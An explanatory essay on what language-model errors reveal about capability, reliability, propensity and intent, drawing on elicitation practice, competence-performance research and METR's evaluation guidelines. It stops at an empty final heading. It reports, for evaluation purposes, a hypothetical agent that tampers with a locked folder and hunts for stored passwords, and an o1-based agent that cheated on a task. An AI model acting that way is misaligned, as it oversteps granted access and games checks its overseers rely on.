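# What a Language Model's Errors Show About Its Capability, Reliability and Intent

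## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are machine-learning systems, trained on very large collections of writing, that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can answer questions, write software and, when connected to suitable tools, operate computers for long stretches with little supervision. They also make mistakes that look absurd to a person. A model that writes a working program may miscount the letters in a word, or support a sound legal argument with a court case that never existed. People hear about these errors alongside warnings that the same models could attack computer networks or escape their operators' control, and many take the errors as evidence against the warnings. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the error and on what the feared action would require.

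### Two inferences that go too far

Written out, the everyday argument looks like this:

1. The model failed at an easy task (it miscounted letters, or invented a source).
2. Anything that fails at an easy task will fail at a harder one.
3. Breaking into a network, or evading the people who run the model, is far harder than counting letters.
4. Therefore the model could not break into a network or evade its operators.

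The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, in which "easy" means easy for people. The rule works fairly well for people. Someone who cannot add will not manage calculus, because people acquire these skills in roughly the same order and build the later ones on the earlier. Machine skills need not develop that way. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) collected counterexamples from systems older than today's language models, in which both the successes and the failures were real. Programs that solved university mathematics problems could fail a kindergarten sum such as a row of ones, and a question-answering system that beat champion quiz players placed Toronto in the United States.

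A better version of the argument replaces premise 2 with a claim about consistency. A long attack needs many steps to go right, and a system that slips on simple steps will probably slip somewhere along the way. This is a serious point, but its force depends on how often the system slips and whether it can notice and retry, and we can't infer either from how silly an error is.

The opposite leap is to conclude, from a model's success on a test that only skilled people pass, that the model has such a person's broad ability in the field and is dangerous wherever that person would be. This inference also assumes that a pattern found in people holds for models. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that identified malignant skin cancers partly by the presence of a ruler, since photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. *What is it for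 a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), gives a toy case for language models. If a model is instructed to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34, its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add.

### Agents and dangerous autonomous action

The warnings mostly concern agents, since a chatbot that miscounts letters does little damage by itself. Agents are language models that act through tools over many steps, issuing a command, reading the result and using it to choose the next command. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and keeps the loop of reasoning, acting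 and observing going without a person at each turn. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its transcript typically records the commands, their results and any text the model wrote along the way.

Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on its scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, where adding explicit reasoning and verification steps let models that had failed to coordinate play reasonably well. The claim "this model cannot do X" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin prefer to identify the model with its bare mathematical function and treat everything else as background conditions, which makes models easier to compare. The whole system matters more when assessing danger, because a bare function cannot act on the world by itself.

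Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators reword instructions, add worked examples, supply tools, or allow more computation before the answer. How much elicitation they should use depends on the purpose of the test. *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, notes that tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find an upper bound, whereas ordinary capability tests often use only as much elicitation as users will apply. A failure under light elicitation is therefore weak evidence about the upper bound.

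"Dangerous autonomous action" means that an agent does serious harm or puts itself beyond human control without a person directing the individual steps. CeSIA reproduces a list of relevant abilities that includes finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people, helping to develop weapons, building new AI systems, and breaking out of the local environment to spread elsewhere. Several abilities on the list, such as long-range planning, are harmless alone but can be dangerous in combination.

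Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A model that cannot produce working malware may still enable an inexperienced programmer to produce some. A model's errors are therefore less reassuring when the concern is misuse by a person. The person may correct a mistake halfway through a task that could have made a model working alone fail.

### Capability, reliability, propensity and intent

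Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts, given suitable tools, instructions and budget. Reliability is how consistently it does what it can do, across repeated attempts and changed conditions. Propensity is how likely it is to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise.

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its software, and one folder on the server is locked. Testers copy the server and instruct the agent to break into the folder. It succeeds in 3 of 20 runs, so it has the capability, but its reliability is poor, at 15%. The testers then set 200 ordinary maintenance jobs in which a file in the locked folder would speed up the work, and the agent can either ask for access or tamper with the lock. It tampers with the lock instead of asking in 2 of the 200 runs, so its tendency to do this without being told to is low, at 1% under these conditions. A person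 who heard only about the 17 failed break-ins would call the agent harmless, but might refuse to use it after hearing only about the 3 successes.

Judging intent requires reading the transcripts of the two odd runs. In the first, the agent ran an installation script from the project's own documentation, and the script happened to reset the folder's permissions. In the second, the agent was denied access to a file, searched the server for stored passwords, found none that worked, and tried another way to reach the file. Intent here means behaviour that is directed at an outcome and adapts to reach it, whether or not the agent is conscious. Only the second transcript contains evidence of intent. The 1% figure overstates the agent's propensity to break in because it counts the first run, which was an accident.

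Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of capability. In their account, a model has a capability, roughly, just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They have a good reason for this. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. In a strict sense it "can" write anything, but nobody would credit it with an ability. "At least some attempts" must therefore mean more often than luck would allow. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses the same idea with two thresholds on the probability P that a model solves a given task. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher value δ, the model solves the task dependably. If P is between ε and δ, results vary a great deal from one attempt to the next.

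The locked folder falls in that middle band, which can be bad enough when the task is harmful. Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern, so the required level of reliability depends on the capability. Treating capability and reliability as the same thing would hide the cases that matter most for safety, where a model rarely succeeds but even rare success is a concern.

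Test scores often mix propensity with capability, which makes the two easy to confuse. CeSIA gives the example of truthfulness. A truthful answer requires both accurate information and a tendency to report it, so a rising truthfulness score may reflect more knowledge without more honesty. The invented court case from the everyday argument is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may lack the information or may tend to give an answer when it could say "I don't know." CeSIA also describes an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model that cheated on a research-engineering task instead of solving it, which left unclear whether the agent could have solved the task properly.

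### Competence and performance

The idea that a failure may hide an ability is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone shows on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how English verbs work, and a reader who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. By contrast, someone who has only spoken English cannot follow Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

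Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, and drew on psychologists' experience with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But when experimenters removed the need for motor control and showed them objects floating without support, the babies stared longer at those than at supported ones, as if surprised. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees and people really do differ in their capacity for language.

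The same pattern occurs with language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss an experiment in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples into the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers on language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, doubting successes and taking failures at face value.

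This line of thought can be abused, because if every failure may be the fault of the circumstances, no failure could ever count against a model. In a dispute over analogies, one group reported that language models match or surpass average human performance on puzzles that transform strings of letters. Critics shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, and the critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The two sides disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it. Millière and Rathkopf count the cause of a failure as an obstacle if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. That criterion is sound but hard to apply without looking inside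 the model. It is easier to change the conditions and run the test again, as the psychologists did with the babies and with Nim. Here, that means giving the model an interpreter. If the model then solves the puzzles, there is good reason to blame the earlier failure on counting.

Many agents already have a code interpreter, so an agent may need only one line of code to count letters that a chatbot miscounts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or directly adjusting a model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if it needs further training. An inability claim states that a model cannot do a specified harmful task under specified conditions. Supporting such a claim requires ruling out a latent capability as well as reporting the model's failures.

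### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity, and the same questions apply to AI agents with little change. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, which depend on its capability and on whatever reliability the harm requires. Motive is whether the agent might attempt them. It corresponds to propensity, and evidence of intent in transcripts is relevant to it. Opportunity depends on what access the agent has, who is watching, and whether the safeguards would stop an attempt. The evaluation organisation METR organises its evidence this way in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

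An observed error is normally evidence about means. It provides little evidence about motive and none about whether safeguards are in place. The scheme also separates situations that look alike from outside. An agent that never gets into the locked folder may lack the skill, may never try, or may try and be stopped by a safeguard. CeSIA remarks that "can't yet do it" and "tries and fails" carry fundamentally different risks. If only a lack of skill keeps the agent out, a more capable model can suddenly remove that protection. Some harm also needs no motive, since access and a script were enough for the maintenance agent to reset the permissions by accident.

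An evaluator who starts from an error should therefore first find its cause, since a miscount caused by a missing tool supports a different conclusion from one caused by a missing ability. If the cause is avoidable, the evaluator should fix it before measuring success rates, which would otherwise reflect the faulty set-up. The evaluator then runs the agent many times, counts how often it succeeds, and compares that rate with what the harmful task requires, which may be one success in fifty tries or fifty correct steps in a row. To judge intent, the evaluator reads the transcripts for signs that the agent's behaviour kept heading for the same outcome when something blocked it. The evaluator can make a claim about the model only after these steps, and should state the scaffold, budget and conditions with it.

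## What a single error can show

### Why one human mistake predicts another

How much an error reveals depends on which other errors usually accompany it. People learn skills in a common order, so a teacher who sees a pupil add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5 can expect the pupil to have trouble with algebra too.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) contrast human errors with those of language models. Human mistakes tend to fall at the edge of what a person knows, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They tend to notice when they don't know enough, and someone who gets calculus questions wrong will often answer the next one with "I don't know." Schneier and Sanders think language models differ on all these points. A model might be as likely to get a calculus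 question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that people learn letters in primary school and build words out of them afterwards. An adult who cannot find the r's in "strawberry" therefore lacks a skill that reading depends on, and we would expect them to have trouble with spelling, dictionaries and much else. A language model starts from chunks of text and picks up what it can about letters along the way, so its grasp of vocabulary and grammar does not depend on knowing them.

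One way to check whether two skills depend on each other is to change one and see whether the other changes. *StringLLM* (2024) reports such a test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Extra training on manipulating strings of characters raised their average scores on those tasks by 39 to 57 percentage points. A child who improved that much at a basic skill would do better at the work that builds on it, but the models' average scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than 1.5 points. These were small models from 2024, and the general tests did not measure dangerous action, but the result is evidence against the idea that poor string handling signals poor ability overall.

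Schneier and Sanders probably overstate how random the errors are. Their essay gives examples but no measurements, and researchers who have measured errors have found patterns. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about the letters in words and found more errors on longer words and on words where the letter in question occurred more often. When the models had to count a letter, the questions that any two models got wrong barely overlapped, but they overlapped a good deal when the models had to find the letter's last position. So a model's errors can follow patterns, but these need not match a school syllabus and may differ between models.

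The same independence also makes successes less informative. Schneier and Sanders say that even if a model understands what makes a product profitable, a business using it would still need to be sure that it won't forget what money is.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

The best-known absurd error is a model's claim that "strawberry" has only two r's. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers that don't themselves show which letters they stand for. The model has to infer spelling from its training text, and do so separately for different forms of the word, because a capital letter or a preceding space changes the tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong,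 2026) lists sixteen ways "strawberry" can appear, which together use 22 distinct tokens.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's failure to count the letters in a word to a limit of perception. Someone who has heard the name "Leicester" all their life but never seen it written will probably miscount its letters, but that wouldn't show that they can't count.

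The errors were common. Uzan and Pinter found that OpenAI's GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, and that the seven models they tested averaged 77%. The models averaged only 32% when asked for the position of a letter's last occurrence. They had to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. By January 2026 many models could answer the stock question about "strawberry", but Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of it.

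The popular perceptual explanation covers only part of the failure. If tokens were the whole problem, counting accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits the word, but Uzan and Pinter found hardly any such link. The correlation between a correct count and the number of tokens averaged −0.05, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, compared with −0.31 for the true count. The perceptual explanation fits questions about position better, since GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell as the token containing the letter grew longer. Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it.

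*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on letter-counting questions whose answer was one, two or three. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact off a model's internal activity. At the end of the word, the probes recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even where the model went on to answer wrongly. The last layers then made the right count less likely and a stock answer more likely. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

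Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found something similar when models counted how often a word repeats in a list. The correct count was readable at every layer after the input, but a block near the end of the network overwrote it with a fixed wrong number. Tokenization did not explain any of the failure.

These findings come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does. Still, an evaluator who blamed the error only on the tokens would have named the wrong cause, or only one of several. The evaluator would be roughly right to dismiss the error, because neither hidden letters nor a late block that favours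 the answer "1" has much to do with finding a flaw in a server.

### Failing despite competence

Letter counting is one example of a more general problem. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is missing. A model can also fail because of auxiliary factors, which are causes outside the ability being tested.

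Sometimes a test demands a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. In a 2024 experiment described by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models track agreement between subject and verb. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better, 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Answering the question also requires the ability to judge grammar, which many fluent speakers lack. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests of false belief, which check whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly thinks. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story.

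A model may also make an error because it can't do enough computation before answering. Theoretical work shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Letting the model write out intermediate steps gets around this. One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples uses an experimental model that repeats its internal processing an adjustable number of times before it answers. The task was to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big." With no change to the model and no hint, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

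Finally, one process in the network may interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks learned a method that works for any sum, but they kept failing at new sums because memorised answers interfered with it. They got new sums right only after further training had removed the memorised answers. The same kind of interference seems to occur in a language model when late blocks spoil a correct letter count.

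Researchers tend to doubt models' successes but not their failures. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this habit comes from a decent motive, the wish to restrain people who see human minds in chatbots, but they doubt that one bias corrects another. Van Duijn and colleagues connect the habit to "anthropodenial", a term the primatologist Frans de Waal coined for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals.

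Millière and Rathkopf support the charge with cases rather than a count of studies, so their view of how common the habit is remains an impression. The charge also fits academic arguments about understanding better than it fits tests for dangerous capabilities, where elicitation is part of the job. Their objection to "mechanistic chauvinism" applies more directly to safety. This is the habit of dismissing a success because the model achieved it in a way a human wouldn't. For example, breaking into a network still counts as a success if the agent used a dull method that no human expert would have the patience for.

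### The sceptics' case

Errors can still be informative. Grzankowski and colleagues, who criticise the sceptical argument, state it fairly. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of those tasks, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes elsewhere. They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would be right to start suspecting that the student had memorised the answers.

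The argument is strongest when an error suggests that a model is answering a question it has memorized instead of the one it was given. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when testers changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

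A sceptic can use such errors to make a serious case against a model's ability to act autonomously. An intruder in an unfamiliar network will find machines that don't match their documentation and defences that no manual describes. The intruder needs a general understanding that carries over to new situations. A model without it will treat the strange network like the familiar ones in its training text, and fail. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents*, a forum post from the GPT-3 period, argued that humans have an advantage in handling unfamiliar situations, because drivers avoid disaster by responding cautiously to what they don't understand, for instance by slowing down.

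Some recent writers defend parts of this case. Datta and colleagues write that if models cannot do elementary operations such as identifying letters, "their robustness on more complex reasoning tasks may rest on unstable foundations." Schneier and Sanders write that "the seemingly random inconsistency of LLMs makes it hard to trust their reasoning" in complex problems with many steps, and they want AI to make decisions only in uses that suit its actual abilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as human, draws a similar conclusion about ethics: "These failures are evidence against attributing robust moral competence to current LLMs." These passages are about reasoning, decisions and morals, and extending them to cyberattacks requires assuming that an attack needs the same understanding that models are said to lack.

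Grzankowski and colleagues answer that people also fail in isolated, predictable ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, overlooking that it was Noah's Ark. The question resembles a familiar one closely enough to trigger the familiar answer. Psychologists don't conclude from this that people cannot reason, and the surgeon riddle may work on models in much the same way. A riddle also allows only one attempt and gives no feedback. By contrast, an agent that wrongly assumes a machine is configured in the usual way will normally get an error message, and an evaluator can directly measure whether it then corrects itself.

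Yet Grzankowski and colleagues concede that "a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could provide strong evidence" against an ability. So the two sides disagree mostly about how wide the pattern is, and a single funny answer cannot settle that. Failures that spread across a whole skill and persist after obvious help are much better evidence for the sceptic. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) found some when it gave three models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, problems about arrangements in space. A separate language model sorted the failed attempts by cause. Even with tools doing some of the computation, the most common remaining failure in all three models was an answer that worked locally but broke a constraint on the whole. One weakness is that the sorting depends on one model's judgment of others. Even so, repeatedly missing constraints on the whole matters far more for planning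 a long operation than miscounting the r's in a word.

### Excuses that can fail

The earlier objection also applies to auxiliary factors. If a defender can use them to excuse every failure, nobody can test the claim that a model has an ability.

The objection rules out some excuses but not others. An excuse names a cause, so we can test it by removing that cause. If a model miscounts letters because its input doesn't show them, then supplying the letters should reduce the miscounts. A defender should therefore say in advance which repair would remove the failure. The repair must not do the task for the model, as telling it that "strawberry" has three r's would. If the repair works, the excuse was good. Otherwise the defender has to give up the excuse, and the failure becomes stronger evidence than before because one innocent explanation has been ruled out.

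Several groups have tested the tokenization explanation in this way, with mixed results. Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same data in the same order, and built the spelling of each token into one of them. That version counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. Both versions scored zero at reversing words, and usually repeated the word forwards. The lack of spelling information explained some of the miscounting, but the failure to reverse words must have had another cause. Rabe and colleagues think reversal requires a step-by-step procedure that the model had not learned.

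Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a larger and more effective repair in *Bolmo*. They converted an existing model with about 7 billion parameters so that it read bytes, which for English text are single characters. They tested it on *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark that compares tasks on letters with tasks on whole words to separate not understanding the task from not seeing the letters. The score rose from 56.9 to 78.6. The researchers had also added training examples in the style of the benchmark, but the converted model still scored higher when they gave the original the same data. Three earlier byte-reading models had scored between 50.8 and 54.2, below the original model, so access to letters evidently helps only a model that has also learned to use them.

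*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that every model counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than those in the comparison lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result rules out only the simple version of the excuse, that more tokens mean more errors.

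The claim that interference spoiled a correct count can be tested in the same way. Venkatesh disabled the late block that seemed to overwrite the count, and the wrong answer changed. This confirms that the block was a cause of the error, but the new answer would also have to be correct to show that the model could otherwise count.

A model's explanation of why it failed is poor evidence of the cause. *DistressBench* (2026) examines how models reply to people in crisis, where a reply with something missing looks the same whether the model could not supply it or left it out. Given their own accounts of what was missing, models met the criterion in only 53.2% of their new replies. They also often argued that the omission had been right.

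A determined defender can still propose another repair after each failure. There is no set point at which to stop, but each failed repair makes the next excuse less likely to be true, and an excuse offered without a repair deserves no weight.

### Putting numbers on an error

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Call C the claim that a model has a particular dangerous capability, and E the error that someone has observed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C after seeing E:

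P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability that the model has the capability, as estimated before anyone saw the error. The rest of the formula compares how often the error occurs in models that have the capability with how often it occurs in models that lack it. An error that is equally common in both groups doesn't change the probability, however silly it looks.

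Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, so the prior is 30%. (All the figures here are invented for illustration.) The first error is an unrelated slip, such as a miscounted letter, which appears in 20% of the models with the capability and 25% of those without it. That makes 60 models with the capability and 175 without it. Seeing the slip therefore lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 30% to 60 in 235, or about 26%.

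The second error is a failure, after thorough elicitation, on a step the dangerous task requires. Only 5% of capable models would fail under those conditions, compared with 90% of incapable ones. That gives 15 capable models and 630 incapable ones that fail, so about 2% of the models that fail are capable.

Two further cases show where the disagreements lie.

| Observed error | Chance if capable | Chance if incapable | Probability of capability afterwards |
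|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slip | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| The same slip, if it reveals missing general understanding | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Failure on a required step, after one quick attempt | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Failure on a required step, after thorough elicitation | 5% | 90% | 2% |

The sceptic and the sceptic's critics can agree on the rule, the prior and the slip, but disagree about what share of incapable models would make it. A sceptic who thinks the slip reflects a general lack of understanding will expect nearly all of them to make it. If 80% did, the slip would cut the probability that the model is capable to about 10%. The sceptic's view is a claim about how errors and abilities go together across models, so it needs evidence from comparing models. The *StringLLM* result, where one skill improved greatly while general scores stayed the same, is a reason to doubt the claim for slips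 with text. For failures to keep a whole plan consistent, a share well above 25% seems more plausible.

Many small slips can add up to strong evidence against capability only if they are independent. Each slip of the first kind multiplies the odds of capability by 0.8, so thirteen independent slips would lower the odds about as much as the one failure on a required step. Thirteen miscounted words are not independent, and are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirteen. Errors that circulate online are also a biased sample, because people share the ridiculous answers and ignore the thousands of ordinary ones.

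In the table's last two rows, the model fails the same required step. A failure after one quick attempt barely changes the estimate, because a capable model might fail for many reasons. The estimate drops from 22% to 2% only because the capable model's chance of failure drops from 60% to 5%. An evaluator can claim the 5% figure only after finding and fixing the other possible causes of failure.

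## Sorting failures and removing the avoidable ones

An evaluator who repairs an agent's problems as they turn up, and stops when the score looks about right, can arrive at almost any score. The evaluator therefore needs to set rules for which failures to repair before starting. METR published such rules in 2024, in elicitation guidelines written mainly with autonomous action in mind.

METR wants to know what a model could do after other people have put a moderate amount of work into improving it, which may be more than it does when the evaluator first tests it. A thief or an employee might retrain the model, and users of a widely available model will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. Doing all that work in advance would take too long, so the evaluator does the basic part, examines the remaining failures, and treats each one according to how easily someone else could fix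 it.

### The procedure

1. The evaluator gives the model at least some training in following instructions and using tools, then puts it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and keep track of a task too long to fit in the text it can take in at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the strongest.
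2. The agent attempts a development set, which is a collection of practice tasks. The evaluator reads the transcripts, works out why runs failed, and sorts the failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs.
3. The evaluator fixes the spurious failures, tries to reduce the others through training or a better scaffold, and runs the practice tasks again. This goes on until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.
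4. The agent attempts a test set of different tasks. The evaluator reads the failed runs again and corrects for spurious failures even at this stage, but lets the real ones stand. Tradeoffs may go either way, provided the evaluator chose how to treat them during the practice stage.
5. The evaluator writes down why each failed run failed, so that an outsider can check the explanation against the transcript, and declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

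The practice tasks are separate from the test tasks because a repair can help the agent only on the tasks used to develop it. If the settings file is in the same folder in every practice task, a hint about that folder will raise the practice score without helping the agent on other tasks. A practice score far above the test score suggests that this has happened.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

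A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost every kind of task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. The agent may wait for approval from a person who isn't there, explain how to do the job instead of doing it, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. It may also not know today's date. METR includes ethical refusals in this class too, because declining a task doesn't show that the model would fail at it.

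Real failures have no obvious fix, and nobody can tell beforehand whether more work would help. For example, a model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, lose sight of its goal, or fail to use something it read earlier in the run. The name "real" is slightly misleading, because METR includes failures that a better scaffold would fix if designing it would take a lot of labour. A real failure is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks an ability.

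A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix in one case, but the fix might cause trouble in others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help with that task but lead to careless mistakes in the next.

The two errors in the everyday argument are not easy to dismiss under this scheme. METR lists doing mental arithmetic or logic as a tradeoff if the agent could have written code, and as a real failure if it had no alternative. A miscounted word would presumably be classed the same way, depending on whether the agent could run code. A model that invents a court case is roughly guessing at a fact instead of looking it up. That is also a tradeoff, because an instruction to look everything up would waste effort on things the model already knows.

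METR offers three tests of whether a failure that comes from a model's habits is spurious. First, an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. Second, a language model (METR had GPT-4 in mind) should be able to learn to recognise examples with high accuracy. Third, the mistake should recur in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a sentence in its instructions might fix. If it overestimates as often as it underestimates, it is bad at judging difficulty, and no single sentence will fix that.

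Failures caused by bugs in the agent's code, the task or the computers that run the test are always spurious. But a failure caused by a browsing tool that garbles one website counts as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because the next website may need a different fix.

METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested by experiment whether the three classes behave as it expected. An evaluator who calls a failure spurious is predicting how a fix will work on other tasks, and this is the method's weak point. A METR evaluator later estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half the problems METR had classed as spurious. If that is typical, evaluators are calling too many failures spurious, and they should try the fix before relying on the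 prediction.

### Warning signs in the scores

Some score patterns suggest a faulty test before anyone reads a transcript. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts at the same task. The instructions may have two reasonable readings, the software may crash occasionally, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points. But METR's companion protocol for testing autonomous abilities reports that results can vary greatly between identical agents with identical instructions, even when the evaluator sets the randomness in text generation to zero. Erratic scores are therefore a reason to read the transcripts, though they may have no removable cause.

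Frequent failures on the easiest tasks also suggest a problem with an agent's set-up, whereas people would usually take them as evidence that the model lacks ability. An agent's success rate should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero as they get harder. This inference can be wrong, though, because METR grades difficulty mainly by how long tasks take people, and a task that is quick for a person may be hard for a model.

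A developer usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could abuse the freedom to exclude or repeat runs. METR forbids using this freedom to lower the score, and treats a significant drop after runs are excluded or repeated as evidence of gaming.

### Forty runs and five possible scores

Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts to repair a misconfigured server in a test environment and succeeds in 6. Another 12 are spurious failures, because the scaffold cut off the last lines of the instructions. In 8 the failure reflects a tradeoff, because the agent checked its work so thoroughly that it ran out of budget. The remaining 14 are real failures, because the agent misunderstood how two programs on the server depend on each other.

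The raw score is 6 out of 40, or 15%. METR's guidelines allow an evaluator to count spurious failures as successes, which gives 18 out of 40, or 45%. Counting the tradeoffs as well gives 26 out of 40, or 65%.

All three scores depend on guesses about runs that never got a fair chance to finish. In the raw score, the 12 runs with incomplete instructions count as failures, as if full instructions would not have helped. In the 45% score, all 12 count as successes, although an agent with full instructions can still misunderstand the server. A more realistic estimate comes from the other 28 runs, of which 6 (21%) succeeded. At that rate, the 12 repaired runs would add two or three successes, and the overall rate would be about 21%. If the evaluator also removed the tradeoffs, the best comparison would be the 20 runs that had neither problem, of which 6 (30%) succeeded.

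| Treatment of the 40 runs | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 6 | 15% |
| Spurious failures counted as successes | 18 | 45% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs counted as successes | 26 | 65% |
| Estimate if the evaluator repairs the spurious failures | 8 or 9 | 21% |
| Estimate if the evaluator repairs both | 12 | 30% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the problems occurred at random, which may be wrong. The scaffold might cut off only long instructions, and those might come with harder repairs. In that case the 12 agents would do worse than the other 28 even after the fix.

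It is better to make the repair and rerun the agent, because nobody has to guess. The rerun also tests whether the missing lines stopped the 12 agents. Ideally the evaluator repeats all 40 runs. Many faults slow every run but stop only a few, so repeating only the failed runs would give them a second chance while leaving the scores of runs that succeeded by luck unchanged.

Counting the avoidable failures as successes is still useful when runs are expensive. If a harmful task required success nine times in ten, even 65% would fall short, so fixing these faults could not change the conclusion. However, better elicitation might also remove some of the 14 real failures, so 65% is not a ceiling on the model's ability.

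### When the test is broken

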